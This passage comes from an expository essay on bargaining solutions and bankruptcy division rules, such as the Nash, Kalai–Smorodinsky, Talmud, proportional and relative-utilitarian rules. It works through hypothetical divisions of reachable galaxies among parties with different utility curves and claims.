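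The Nash solution is the division where shifting a little more to Ada would raise her utility by the same percentage as it lowered Ben's. If Ben becomes more cautious, that shift would lower his utility by a smaller percentage, so giving Ada more increases the product of their utilities.

Suppose Ada's utility is her share s and Ben's is the square root of his. Ben is then indifferent between a quarter of the galaxies for certain and a 50% chance of all of them. Equal fractions require

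s = √(1 − s),

which gives Ada 61.8% of the galaxies and Ben 38.2%. Both reach 0.618 of their ideal. The Nash solution maximizes s√(1 − s) and gives Ada 66.7% and Ben 33.3%, so Ben gets fewer galaxies and also a lower fraction of his ideal, 0.577 against her 0.667.

Ben would accept a small certain share in place of a gamble, either because he is afraid of losing or because he runs out of good uses for galaxies. We can't tell which from his curve. A smaller share seems easier to justify in the second case than in the first, but both rules treat the two cases the same.

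Rausser and Simon argue that the theorems are fragile. They show that for any party there is another that does better against every opponent under both rules, even though it is more cautious about all gambles except those that risk a failed negotiation or an outcome about as bad. So caution about gambles between good outcomes needn't leave a party with less. Under the Nash solution, only a party's attitude to outcomes worse than the settlement matters. Ben loses galaxies because he would give up a lot to avoid ending up with almost none.

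The theorems also concern the division of things that parties receive for certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that the effect of caution can change when agreements may be gambles. Suppose Ada and Ben can agree only on a lottery for the whole universe. If losing is no worse than having no agreement, each gets a 50% chance of winning, however cautious either of them is, because the only possible results are 0 and 1 on each party's scale.

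Caution can even help a party if each would rather see the universe empty than see the other win. Suppose that, for each party, winning is worth 2, no agreement is worth 0 and losing is worth −1. Each would then accept any lottery that gave it at least a one-third chance of winning, and the Nash solution gives each a 50% chance. If Ben becomes more cautious, so that losing is worth −2 to him, he refuses any chance below 50%. The Nash solution is now midway between the worst lottery Ben would accept, which gives him a 50% chance, and the worst the other party would accept, which gives Ben a two-thirds chance. Ben's chance of winning therefore rises to 58%.

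### One satiable party and one rival

Differences in shape matter most when one party needs very little. Let Ben's utility from an amount x of the resource be

1 − exp(−x/c),

where c sets the size of his appetite. An amount c brings him to 63% of his ideal, and 5c brings him to 99.3%. Suppose the whole supply is a billion times c. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, c would be 20 galaxies.

Ada's values are linear, so her distance from her ideal is the fraction of the supply that goes to Ben. Writing t for the number of c's he gets, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

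exp(−t) = t / 1,000,000,000.

The answer is t ≈ 17.8, which gives Ben about 357 galaxies and Ada the rest. Both are within two parts in 100 million of their ideal. The Nash solution gives Ben about 20.7c, or 414 galaxies, but the difference hardly matters to either of them.

The earlier version of Ben got 9% of the galaxies, about 1.8 billion, because the last tenth of his utility was spread evenly over all the galaxies beyond the first 1%. So even when a party is easily satisfied, the division depends heavily on how much that party values the last galaxies, which is perhaps the hardest part of the utility curve to know.

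### One satiable party and ten rivals

Suppose Ben bargains with ten parties that have linear values and incompatible aims. If all parties get equal fractions, none of the ten can get above 0.1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution limits Ben to 0.1 as well. Since 1 − exp(−t) = 0.1 at t ≈ 0.105, he gets about 0.105c, or two galaxies, while each of the others gets almost 2 billion.

Most of the loss comes from adding the second rival, which lowers everyone's fraction to a half and Ben's amount from 17.8c to 0.69c. If all ten rivals wanted the same thing done with the same galaxies, they would count as one rival, and everyone could again get very close to their ideal.

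Under the Nash solution, Ben gets about 18.4c. The product of utilities is largest when exp(t) − 1 equals a tenth of the supply left for the other ten, or roughly 100 million in units of c. Ben's extra galaxies reduce each of the others' shares by about 37 out of 2 billion. The table compares both outcomes with an equal division of the galaxies among the eleven parties.

| Division | Ben's galaxies | Ben's fraction of ideal | Each rival's fraction of ideal |
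|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nash | 368 | 0.99999999 | 0.099999998 |
| Equal galaxies | 1.8 billion | 1 (almost exactly) | 0.091 |

This lopsided outcome is Pareto efficient because Ben can gain only if at least one rival loses. The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter, even though the rival would lose a few billionths of its ideal while Ben gained most of his.

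Imai's rule also fails to help Ben, for the same reason. It allows gains that leave nobody worse off, and here every gain takes a galaxy from someone else. Raising Ben above 0.1 would push at least one rival below 0.1, and the rule never lowers the lowest fraction to raise a higher one.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that when one party's gains require a lot of resources, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps everyone's gains small even if much larger ones are possible. In this example, the ten rivals are such parties, since raising any of them by one percentage point of its ideal takes 200 million galaxies. Ben could be almost fully satisfied with a hundred galaxies, but the rule doesn't let him get closer to his ideal than the rivals get to theirs. He would do much better if there were a cap on what the rivals may ask for.

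An egalitarian can still defend the outcome. All eleven parties value what they have as much as a 10% chance of everything, whereas a fair draw for the whole universe would give each only a 9.1% chance. If Ben complains that he is only a tenth of the way to his ideal, each of the other ten can reply that it is no closer to its own.

Rawls argues, in Chen and Hooker's summary, that nobody could rationally accept a policy that makes her the worst-off party unless she would have been even worse off under any other. Under the Nash solution, the ten rivals are the worst off, measured by the fraction of their ideal outcome that they receive, and another division would have given each of them more.

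This defence seems weak when the amount at stake for each rival is two billionths of its ideal. It also depends on measuring what each party gets as a fraction of its ideal. Chen and Hooker point out that Rawls meant his principle to cover goods that any rational person would want, and galaxies look more like such goods than fractions of an ideal do. If we count galaxies instead, Ben is by far the worst off under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with about a billionth of what each rival has. A Rawlsian who counted galaxies would therefore favour the equal division in the last row of the table, which would give Ben more than a billion galaxies he has almost no use for.

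Chen and Hooker want to give priority to the parties in greatest need, but not whatever the loss to others. Their method starts from a measure that counts every party within a chosen distance of the worst-off as if it were equally badly off, and adds the utilities of the rest in full. Applied to fractions of ideal, that measure favours satisfying Ben for any distance below 0.9. It could favour holding him back only at a distance so large that a party at 99% of its ideal counts as disadvantaged when others are at 10%.

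### When equal fractions mean equal galaxies

If n parties each want all of a single resource, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal fractions of their ideal utility, whatever their utility curves look like. It gives them equal amounts of the resource exactly when every party's scaled utility has the same value at a share of 1/n. This holds for any number of parties if their curves have the same shape. Curves of different shapes may cross at 1/n, but adding another party would change the equal share to 1/(n+1), where the curves would usually differ.

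## 1982 to 2011: replacing the best outcome by a claim or reference point

When Ben bargained with ten rivals, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave him only a tenth of his ideal because it compared each rival's share with the whole universe. A rival with 2 billion galaxies counted as a tenth of the way to its ideal. From the 1980s, economists studied rules with a different benchmark, such as what a party is owed or what an earlier agreement gave it. The simplest of these rules come from bankruptcy.

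### An estate too small for its claims

A bankruptcy problem consists of an estate E and claims c₁, …, cₙ that add up to at least E. A division rule gives each claimant between zero and its full claim, and the awards add up to E. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of such problems to Barry O'Neill, whose *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* appeared as a discussion paper in 1980 and in a journal in 1982.

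Four rules matter most here. In each formula, λ is whatever number makes the awards add up to the estate.

- The proportional rule pays every claimant the same fraction of its claim, λcᵢ.
- The constrained equal awards rule pays every claimant the same amount, except that nobody gets more than it claims: min(cᵢ, λ).
- The constrained equal losses rule takes the same amount off every claim, except that nobody goes below zero: max(cᵢ − λ, 0).
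- The Talmud rule depends on whether the estate covers half of the total claims. If it doesn't, the rule applies constrained equal awards to the half-claims. If it does, everyone gets half of its claim, and the rule applies constrained equal losses to the other halves to divide what remains.

In *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, Aumann and Maschler (1985) reconstructed the last rule from an ancient passage whose numbers had puzzled commentators for centuries. In the passage, three creditors are owed 100, 200 and 300. They share an estate of 100 equally, get 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200, and get 50, 100 and 150 from an estate of 300.

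The explanation uses another passage, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and they receive three quarters and one quarter. The second person concedes half the garment, so they split equally only the half that both claim. In the bankruptcy passage, any two creditors divide their combined award in the same way. When the estate is 200, for instance, the first two creditors receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 and so concedes 25 to the second, and they split the other 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division in which every pair of creditors shares its combined award this way, and that the Talmud rule produces it.

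### When everyone claims the whole estate

If n claimants each claim the whole estate E, each of the following rules gives every claimant E/n. The proportional rule gives each claimant 1/n of its claim. Constrained equal awards divides the estate equally because no claim is below E/n. Under constrained equal losses, the claims exceed the estate by (n − 1)E, so each claimant loses (n − 1)E/n. Under the Talmud rule, the half-claims add up to nE/2, which is at least E when there are two or more claimants, so the rule applies constrained equal awards to the half-claims.

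Any rule that treats equal claims equally would do the same, so the agreement between these four is no stronger evidence than the agreement between the bargaining rules. But Aumann and Maschler's description of the problem helps explain the equal shares. They say that a group of creditors can secure, without going to court, whatever remains after every creditor outside the group gets its full claim. If one outsider claims the whole estate, nothing remains. A claim to everything therefore works like a veto, just as Ada's refusal leaves all parties with nothing. Someone who claims only a tenth of the estate has a much weaker veto, because the others could pay that claim in full and still have nine tenths to share.

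Aumann and Maschler suggest that if somebody claims more than the whole estate, the excess is irrelevant, since nobody can get more than the whole estate. Under some rules, though, the excess changes the result. Suppose Ada claims every reachable galaxy and Ben claims every observable galaxy, which is more than 20 times as many. The proportional rule would give Ben over 95% of the reachable ones, and constrained equal losses would give him all of them. Constrained equal awards and the Talmud rule would give each of them half. The first two rules would do the same only if Ben's claim were first reduced to the size of the estate.

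### A modest claim among large ones

The four rules give different results once one party claims less, for example when the estate is 100, Ben claims 10, and two rivals claim 100 each.

| Rule | Ben | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4.76 | 47.62 |
| Constrained equal awards | 10 | 45 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 50 |
| Talmud | 5 | 47.5 |

The claims add up to 210, so the proportional rule gives each claimant 47.6% of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives Ben his full claim, because it is less than an equal share, and splits the other 90 between his rivals. Under constrained equal losses, the claimants must lose 110 in total. An equal split would take 36.67 from each, but Ben has only 10 to lose, so he gets nothing and his rivals lose 50 each. Under the Talmud rule, the half-claims of 5, 50 and 50 add up to 105, slightly more than the estate, so Ben gets his 5 and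 his rivals share the rest.

O'Neill also proposed treating the problem as a game, as Thomson describes. Each claimant stakes its claim on particular parts of the estate, and those who stake the same part share it equally. Ben can only stake parts that his rivals have also staked, so he gets a third of his 10, or 3.33.

The differences grow with the number of large claims. Suppose Ben wants only the Milky Way, and each of the other 8 billion people wants all 20 billion reachable galaxies. Constrained equal awards gives him the Milky Way, and everyone else still gets about two and a half galaxies. The Talmud rule gives him half the Milky Way, and constrained equal losses gives him nothing. Under the proportional rule, everyone gets about one eight-billionth of their claim, which for Ben is about 25 stars.

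### Bankruptcy rules as bargaining solutions

Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, turned each bankruptcy problem into a bargaining problem and recovered old division rules by applying well-known bargaining solutions. If each party's utility equals the amount it receives, up to its claim, the feasible set contains every list of awards that gives no party more than its claim and totals no more than the estate. If the parties fail to agree, everyone gets nothing.

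A party's best outcome in this set is its claim or the whole estate, whichever is smaller. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its best outcome, so it matches the proportional rule once we reduce any claim larger than the estate to the size of the estate. In the example, the best outcomes are 10, 100 and 100, the common fraction is 0.476, and Ben gets 4.76.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the awards. Moving a unit from a party with more to a party with less raises the product, so the solution makes the awards as equal as possible without giving any party more than its claim. This is the constrained equal awards rule. Ben gets 10 and his rivals get 45 each, for a product of 20,250, compared with about 10,800 for the proportional awards. The Nash solution can reproduce the proportional rule only if we first raise each party's utility to the power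 of its claim, which gives larger claims more weight.

The match with the proportional rule also explains why Ben's share fell to 37.5%, or 60/160, when the law barred him from holding more than 60% of the galaxies. The garment rule would have given him only 30%, because he would concede 40% to Ada and they would split the contested 60% equally.

The same thing happens to a party that sincerely wants little as to one under a legal limit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give Ben 33.3 units if he valued all 100 as his two rivals do, but it gives him 4.76 because he has no use for more than 10. With m rivals who want everything, Ben always gets less than 1/m of what he wants, however little that is, so with two rivals he gets less than half.

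### The incentive to overclaim

Under three of the rules, Ben can get the 10 he needs by exaggerating his claim. He has to claim 22.2 under the proportional rule and 20 under the Talmud rule. Constrained equal losses gives him nothing until he claims more than 50, and he has to claim 65 to get 10. Under constrained equal awards, he gets 10 without exaggerating.

That advantage disappears if Ben can sell what he doesn't need. Under constrained equal awards, he gets 10 if he honestly claims 10, but 33.3 if he claims 100, and he could trade the extra 23.3 for something else he wants.

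A creditor usually has a contract that a court can inspect, but nobody can easily check how many galaxies would satisfy Ben. Thomson reports a result by Corchón and Herrero for procedures in which claimants can understate their claims but not overstate them. In that setting, a rule can be carried out by a procedure in which each party has a best strategy regardless of what the others do, provided that a larger claim always brings a strictly larger award. The proportional rule has this property, but the same property gives claimants a reason to exaggerate when they can.

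The second result, by Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, concerns a game in which the players' options don't depend on their true claims. Under certain conditions, equal division is the only equilibrium, the only outcome where no player would gain by changing its own strategy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems likely to have a similar problem if nobody can verify what the parties want. Parties with modest aims would claim to want everything, and the rule would divide the prize equally, including the parts some of them can't use.

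A party that already wants everything can't raise its claim, but it may be able to pose as several parties. Constrained equal awards gives Ben no reason to exaggerate his claim, but it rewards a rival for splitting its claim. If one of Ben's rivals replaces its claim of 100 with two claims of 50 under different names, Ben still gets 10, but the other 90 is now split three ways, so this rival collects 60 instead of 45. Under the proportional rule, two claims of 50 bring in as much as one claim of 100.

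### Putting claims into the bargaining problem

So far, the claims have been amounts of a resource that the parties value at an even rate. Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, added claims to bargaining problems in general. Besides a feasible set and a disagreement point, their model has a claims point, which lists the utility that each party claims and lies outside the feasible set. Their proportional solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point d to the claims point c:

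u = d + λ(c − d), with λ as large as possible.

Every party therefore gets the same fraction of the gain it claims. The formula differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula only in using c instead of the ideal point.

If every party claims the whole universe, the claims point is the unlimited ideal point, and the shares are the same as under the unlimited version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with or without fallbacks.

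The claims point does affect how the outcome responds to changes in the feasible set. Suppose the law limiting Ben to 60% is in force, but both parties still claim everything. The proportional solution gives them half each, because half is within Ben's limit, and repealing the law would not change this. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the repeal would reduce Ada's share by an eighth of the universe.

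More generally, if the disagreement point and the claims stay fixed, a larger feasible set never makes anyone worse off under the proportional solution. This is a stronger form of monotonicity than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies. The proportional solution is the only rule for dividing a prize that combines this monotonicity with weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance when parties can throw utility away but one can gain only at another's expense.

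To see why, we can choose units so that everyone's disagreement utility is 0 and everyone's claim is 1. The proportional solution then gives every party the same utility x. Now suppose a smaller problem has the same claims, but each party can get anything from 0 to x whatever the others get. Symmetry and weak efficiency require everyone to get x in this problem. The original feasible set contains the smaller one, so monotonicity requires everyone to get at least x in the original problem too. Nobody can get more than x there unless someone else gets less, so everyone gets exactly x. The argument works for any number of parties, but it can't be used for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because shrinking the feasible set this way would also lower everyone's ideal.

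The proportional solution can still waste resources. In Cleo's problem, if all three parties claim their ideals, it gives her only half the utility she could have had, just as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) fixes this as Imai did, by continuing to raise some parties' utilities after the others can't gain any more. The paper does the same for a rival solution that subtracts the same amount of utility from every claim. With linear values, that rival corresponds to constrained equal losses, so it would leave Ben with nothing in the example with an estate of 100.

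Economists have also done the reverse, extending bankruptcy rules to utilities. *Proportionality, Equality, and Duality in Bankruptcy Problems with Nontransferable Utility* (Dietzenbacher, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues, 2016) derives a general proportional rule and a relative version of constrained equal awards from axioms. Such extensions matter when the parties want different things done with the galaxies, because one party's loss of utility then needn't equal another's gain.

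### Starting from an earlier agreement

A reference outcome is something the parties could all have at once, such as the terms of an expired treaty or a partial agreement, whereas a claim is the amount one party may ask for. Gupta and Livne (1988), in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, assume that the reference outcome is better for everyone than conflict, that it leaves room for improvement, and that everyone agrees the final settlement should improve on it.

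Their solution moves from the reference outcome r toward the ideal point U and stops at the edge of the feasible set:

u = r + λ(U − r), with λ as large as possible.

Gupta and Livne show that only this solution meets all their requirements. It has the same properties as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties, except that gains are measured from r. In particular, a larger feasible set doesn't hurt anyone if the reference outcome and the ideal point stay the same. The disagreement point now matters only because it limits how much each party could get with the others' consent.

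Suppose Ada and Ben have linear values and no fallbacks, and have provisionally agreed that Ada gets 40% of the galaxies and Ben gets 10%, with the other half still unsettled. Ada is 60 percentage points short of having everything, and Ben is 90 short. The solution closes a third of each gap, so Ada ends up with 60% and Ben with 40%. If Ada had a fallback of 5%, her share would rise only to about 60.7%.

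Balakrishnan, Gómez and Vohra (2011), in *The Tempered Aspirations solution for bargaining problems with a reference point*, use the same information differently. Their solution starts from the disagreement point, but it lowers what each party aspires to. Ada's tempered aspiration, a, is the most she could get while everyone else gets at least their reference utility. The solution is then

u = d + λ(a − d), with λ as large as possible.

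In the example, Ada can aspire to 90%, because Ben already has 10% in the provisional agreement, and Ben can aspire to 60%. Their shares are in the ratio 90 to 60, so Ada again gets 60% and Ben 40%. Balakrishnan and colleagues call their solution a dual version of Gupta and Livne's and, like them, derive it from axioms. They also describe it as a case of Chun and Thomson's proportional solution in which the claims come from the bargaining problem itself.

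When two parties with linear values divide one resource, Gupta and Livne's solution and the tempered aspirations solution always give the same shares, even if the parties have fallbacks. The solutions can differ when there are three parties. Suppose the provisional agreement gives Ada 60% and two others 5% each, with 30% unsettled. Gupta and Livne's solution gives Ada 65.2% and the others 17.4% each. Under tempered aspirations, Ada can aspire to 90% and each of the others to 35%, so Ada gets 56.25% and they get about 21.9% each. This is less than Ada's provisional 60%, which is a problem if everyone had agreed that the settlement should improve on the provisional agreement.

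A reference outcome can therefore influence both where the parties start and what they aspire to. A later paper, *Between anchors and aspirations*, uses a separate parameter for the strength of each influence and obtains a family of solutions. If the provisional split of 40% for Ada and 10% for Ben had no influence, each would get half. If it had full influence on both the starting point and the aspirations, they would split the unsettled half equally, and Ada would get 65%.

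When everyone wants everything and has no fallback, all of these solutions give equal shares unless a reference outcome treats the parties differently. Ada's extra 10% or 15% comes entirely from the provisional agreement.

### Who decides what a party may claim?

The main objection to limiting claims is that bargaining theory was supposed to determine how to divide the prize, and a limit on claims already settles part of that. In a bankruptcy, contracts have settled who is owed what before anyone applies a rule. Aumann and Maschler point out that the creditors' claims are all valid and there isn't enough money, whereas the two people holding the garment can't both be right about who owns it. Ada and Ben's wishes for the universe fit neither description, because they have no contracts and wanting a galaxy isn't a reason to think one owns it.

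The problem gets worse as the limits get tighter. If the claims add up to exactly the estate, every bankruptcy rule pays them in full, so whoever set the claims has already decided the division. When the claims exceed the estate, knowing them may not be enough to pick a rule. Thomson describes a survey by Bosmans and Schokkaert in which respondents leaned toward proportional division when a bankrupt firm owed money to investors, but toward more equal division when the same kind of shortfall affected pensions.

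Engineers can avoid this difficulty because the targets they set are for objectives rather than people. Binois and colleagues describe a design method that replaces the ideal point with a target level for each objective, so a designer might set a lower target for speed than for safety. In bargaining, Ada would want an explanation if someone told her that she could claim only a tenth of the universe.

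The best reply is probably that leaving claims unlimited is also a view about entitlement. When the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures Ada's outcome against having every galaxy, it treats her as a bankruptcy court would treat a creditor owed the entire estate. Someone who doubts that anybody is entitled to claim the whole universe has as much reason to question that benchmark as a lower one.

A limit on claims also need not be a full theory of who should get what. Suppose Ben has a use for 100 galaxies and ten rivals each want all 20 billion. If everyone may claim everything, each party gets a tenth of its claim, so Ben gets 10 galaxies. If nobody may claim more than 20% of the universe, each party gets half its claim, so Ben gets 50. With a limit of 10%, he gets practically all of his 100. The rivals receive equal shares in all three cases, so the limit doesn't favour any of them over the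 others. Under the 10% limit, each rival gets about 2 billion galaxies, only 9 fewer than with no limit.

But this doesn't tell us whether the limit should be 10% or 20%, and for Ben that choice is worth half of everything he wants. A reference outcome that everyone has already accepted could settle the matter without a theory of justice, though it would preserve any advantage that one party had when they accepted it. The parties could also remove unjust outcomes from the feasible set before measuring anyone's best outcome, but this again requires some agreement about what is unjust. If Ada and Ben can't agree on any of this, they could still use the Nash solution. In the example with ten rivals, it gives Ben all 100 galaxies without any limit on what the others may claim.

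## 1998 to 2024: adding up utilities scaled from worst to best

Relative utilitarianism also protects a party with modest needs. When Ben had an appetite of about 20 galaxies and faced ten rivals who each wanted all 20 billion, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave him two galaxies and the Nash solution gave him 368. Maximizing the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 gives him 414, because up to that point one more galaxy adds more to his scaled utility than it would to a rival's. He would get 414 whether he had one rival or a thousand. But the rule doesn't determine how the ten rivals divide the remaining galaxies, since splitting them equally gives the same total as giving them all to one rival.

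The scaling that protects Ben also causes this tie, so how much the tie counts against the rule depends partly on how good the reasons for the scaling are.

### Where equal weights come from

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities if it respects unanimous preferences and if both society and every party compare lotteries by expected utility. But the weights can be any positive numbers, so Ada could count a thousand times as much as Ben.

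In 1998 the economists Edi Karni and Amrita Dhillon each published axioms meant to determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, report errors in Dhillon's paper and don't know whether it can be repaired. Later papers build on a result in *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), which starts from the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. No method for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of these conditions at once. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each party ranks those two. Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition.

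*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example that shows why Arrow's condition is too strict. Three options have utilities of 1, 0 and α for one party and 0, 1 and α for the other. We can read them as Ada having everything, Ben having everything, and a compromise. Both parties rank the compromise second whenever α is between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking whether α is 0.01 or 0.99. It seems more reasonable to rank the compromise last when α is 0.01 and first when α is 0.99.

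Dhillon and Mertens therefore let strength of preference count. In plain words, their axioms are roughly these:

- Individualism: if no party cares which option society picks, society is indifferent too.
- Non-triviality: society isn't indifferent between all options in every case.
- No ill will: when only one party cares, society doesn't simply reverse that party's wishes.
- Anonymity: the parties' names don't matter.
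- Monotonicity: suppose society is indifferent between two options, and a party that cared about nothing comes to prefer one of them. Society doesn't then turn against that option.
- Continuity: small changes in preferences have small effects, in a specially defined sense.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every party. If the parties change their minds only about redundant options, society's ranking of the others stays the same.

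Only relative utilitarianism satisfies them all. Börgers and Choo give a simpler version that makes it easier to see how such axioms lead to equal weights. They require that the trade-off between Ada's and Ben's scaled utilities depend only on Ada's and Ben's preferences, which rules out extra weight for someone whose tastes are unusual. Their version of the redundancy axiom then rules out giving someone less weight for having bad taste. Each party's weight is therefore a constant, and anonymity makes the constants equal.

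### Giving everything to one person

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, derives the weights from an axiom about the outcome each party wants most. Under this axiom, people agree, whatever their other differences, that always giving all of society's resources to one person is as bad as always giving them to any other. Suppose having everything is worth A to Ada and B to Ben, and having nothing is worth 0 to both. If their weights are v and w, the weighted sum is vA when Ada has everything and wB when Ben does. The axiom requires these sums to be equal, so the weights must be proportional to 1/A and 1/B, the inverse of each person's utility from having everything.

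The axiom has an awkward consequence when values are linear. If society ranks Ada having everything equal to Ben having everything, and compares lotteries by expected utility, then a coin toss between the two outcomes is as good as either. Ada and Ben are each indifferent between this coin toss and an equal split. If society is indifferent whenever all the parties are, the equal split is therefore no better than giving everything to Ada. The same argument applies to a 70/30 division, using a lottery that gives Ada a 70% chance of having everything and Ben a 30% chance. Under these assumptions, every way of dividing the whole universe is as bad as a dictatorship.

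The same argument works for any number of parties, and the scaled total is always 1. Yu's distance rule with an exponent of 1 produces the same tie, and so does the sum of scaled gains in *Gains from trade* if everyone gets nothing by default.

We can avoid the tie and keep linear values only by rejecting a step in the argument. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) mentions the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that judging lotteries by expected value ignores fair distribution. On this view, tossing a coin can be better than handing Ada everything, because the toss gives Ben a chance. The equal split is then better too, because both parties like it as much as the toss. An egalitarian could also deny that the toss is as good as the split, since the toss always ends with one person owning the universe. This objection seems to me harder to accept, because anyone who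 thinks the split strictly better will probably still choose it when both parties slightly prefer the toss.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach equal weights by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. The strength of a preference is the difference in scaled utility between the two options. When Ada gains 0.3 and Ben loses 0.3, a weighted sum stays the same only if their weights are equal. The rest of the proof shows that every pair of people has such a conflict.

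For galaxies, the tie follows directly from this axiom. Moving from an equal split to giving Ada everything raises her utility by 0.5 and lowers Ben's by 0.5, so society must be indifferent between the two. The axiom is easier to accept for small conflicts between people who are about equally well off. Karni and Weymark discuss a similar axiom by Raschka, whose argument for indifference works only if we can't compare how well off the two people are. An egalitarian would insist on comparing them here, because Ben ends up with nothing and Ada with everything.

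Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their scale rests on a moral judgement that people should be treated as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They also ask why we shouldn't measure strength of preference by, for example, the square root of the difference in scaled utility, and they call their own answers contentious.

### A slight bend in one curve

An exact tie might seem harmless, because nobody's values are perfectly linear. But a tiny departure from linearity can decide the whole division. Let Ada's utility be her share and Ben's be tᵇ, where t is his share and b is slightly below 1. The total is

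(1 − t) + tᵇ.

Ben should receive galaxies as long as one more raises his scaled utility by more than it lowers Ada's. This holds until his share t reaches b^(1/(1 − b)). The table compares his share under this rule and the other two.

| Ben's exponent b | Sum of scaled utilities | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |
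| 0.5 | 25% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 16.5% | 9.1% |

With an exponent of 0.99, Ben is barely more cautious than Ada. He would swap half the universe for a 50.35% chance of all of it, while she would accept a 50% chance. This difference hardly changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions, but maximizing the sum of scaled utilities gives Ben about 2.7 billion fewer galaxies than an equal split would, and raises the sum only from 1.0035 to 1.0037.

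Under this rule, where a party's utility curve bends affects the split more than how much it bends. Suppose Ben values each galaxy in his first tenth of the universe one part in a million more than Ada does on the common scale, and each later galaxy very slightly less. The rule gives him exactly a tenth. If the change comes at nine tenths instead, he gets nine tenths. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him almost exactly half in both cases.

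If Ben's utility curve bends the other way, with an exponent of 1.01, every division between the extremes has a total below 1, so the rule allows only giving everything to one party or holding a lottery over who gets it. The rule doesn't require the lottery to be fair, whereas the other two solutions select a fair coin toss.

Börgers and Choo give a small example of the same jump. One party's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.5(1 − ε) and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so the second option is best for every positive ε but ties with the others when ε is 0. This is why Dhillon and Mertens needed their special definition of continuity.

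A defender of the rule can reply that the totals are almost equal near the tie, so choosing the wrong division loses very little. That is true if only the total matters, but it won't persuade Ben, who could get either a tenth or nine tenths of the universe depending on a difference too small to measure.

If all parties have the same utility curve, and each additional galaxy matters less than the last (as with an exponent of 0.99), the rule selects equal shares, which give a larger total than any other division.

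### Which outcomes set the scale

Dhillon and Mertens don't want the scale to depend on which options are under discussion. In a passage that Brandl quotes, they say it should cover a set of alternatives wide enough to include each person's best and worst, "limited only by feasibility and justice". It may be feasible for one party to own the universe, but it is harder to believe that this would be just.

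Excluding the outcome in which one party has everything does not by itself make the rule select equal shares. Suppose justice forbids anyone to hold more than 60% of the galaxies, and leaving galaxies empty remains possible. Each party's scaled utility now rises from 0 to 1 as its share rises from nothing to 60%. With linear values, the total is 1/0.6 for every full division that respects the limit, so a division of 60% to 40% still ties with equal shares. Only a limit of 50% would select equal shares, and then the limit would settle the division without the rule.

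Limiting how much one party may hold can increase that party's share. Under the law that bars only Ben from holding more than 60%, each galaxy adds 1/0.6 times as much to his scaled utility as to Ada's. The rule therefore gives him the full 60%, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cut his share to 37.5%. This gives Ben an incentive to argue that it would be unjust for him to own everything, provided nobody argues the same about Ada.

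Even this result depends on allowing galaxies to be left empty, which nobody wants. If that is also ruled out, Ada's share can range from 40% to 100% and Ben's from 0 to 60%. Both ranges are equally long, so every permitted division ties again.

Dhillon and Mertens hold that the correct scale depends on the person's own preferences and on "the philosophy of the state adopted". That can work for a country choosing a tax system, but parties dividing the reachable universe may not share a state that could supply such a philosophy.

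Brandl thinks equal ranges are tenable only if the feasible outcomes include a best possible and a worst possible outcome for every party. We can then plausibly assume that the difference in satisfaction between the two is the same for everyone. A choice about a single dollar fails this test, because a dollar matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. A contest for every reachable galaxy comes closer to passing, at least for parties whose main aims depend on galaxies. Someone who cares mostly about other things might gain little satisfaction even from having the whole universe. If we drop anonymity, we could give such a person a lower weight, but Brandl points out that choosing the weights is then a separate ethical problem.

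Brandl also extends the rule to parties who disagree about facts, by averaging their beliefs before adding their scaled utilities. This matters when the parties could fight instead of sharing. Suppose Ada and Ben could fight for the universe, the fight would destroy a tenth of the galaxies, and each is 90% sure of winning. Each then expects 0.81 from fighting, compared with 0.5 from an equal split. Brandl describes a version of relative utilitarianism by Yves Sprumont that uses each party's own beliefs. Under that version, the fight scores 1.62 and any peaceful division scores 1. With averaged beliefs, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the fight scores only 0.9 and sharing is better.

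### Two other scales

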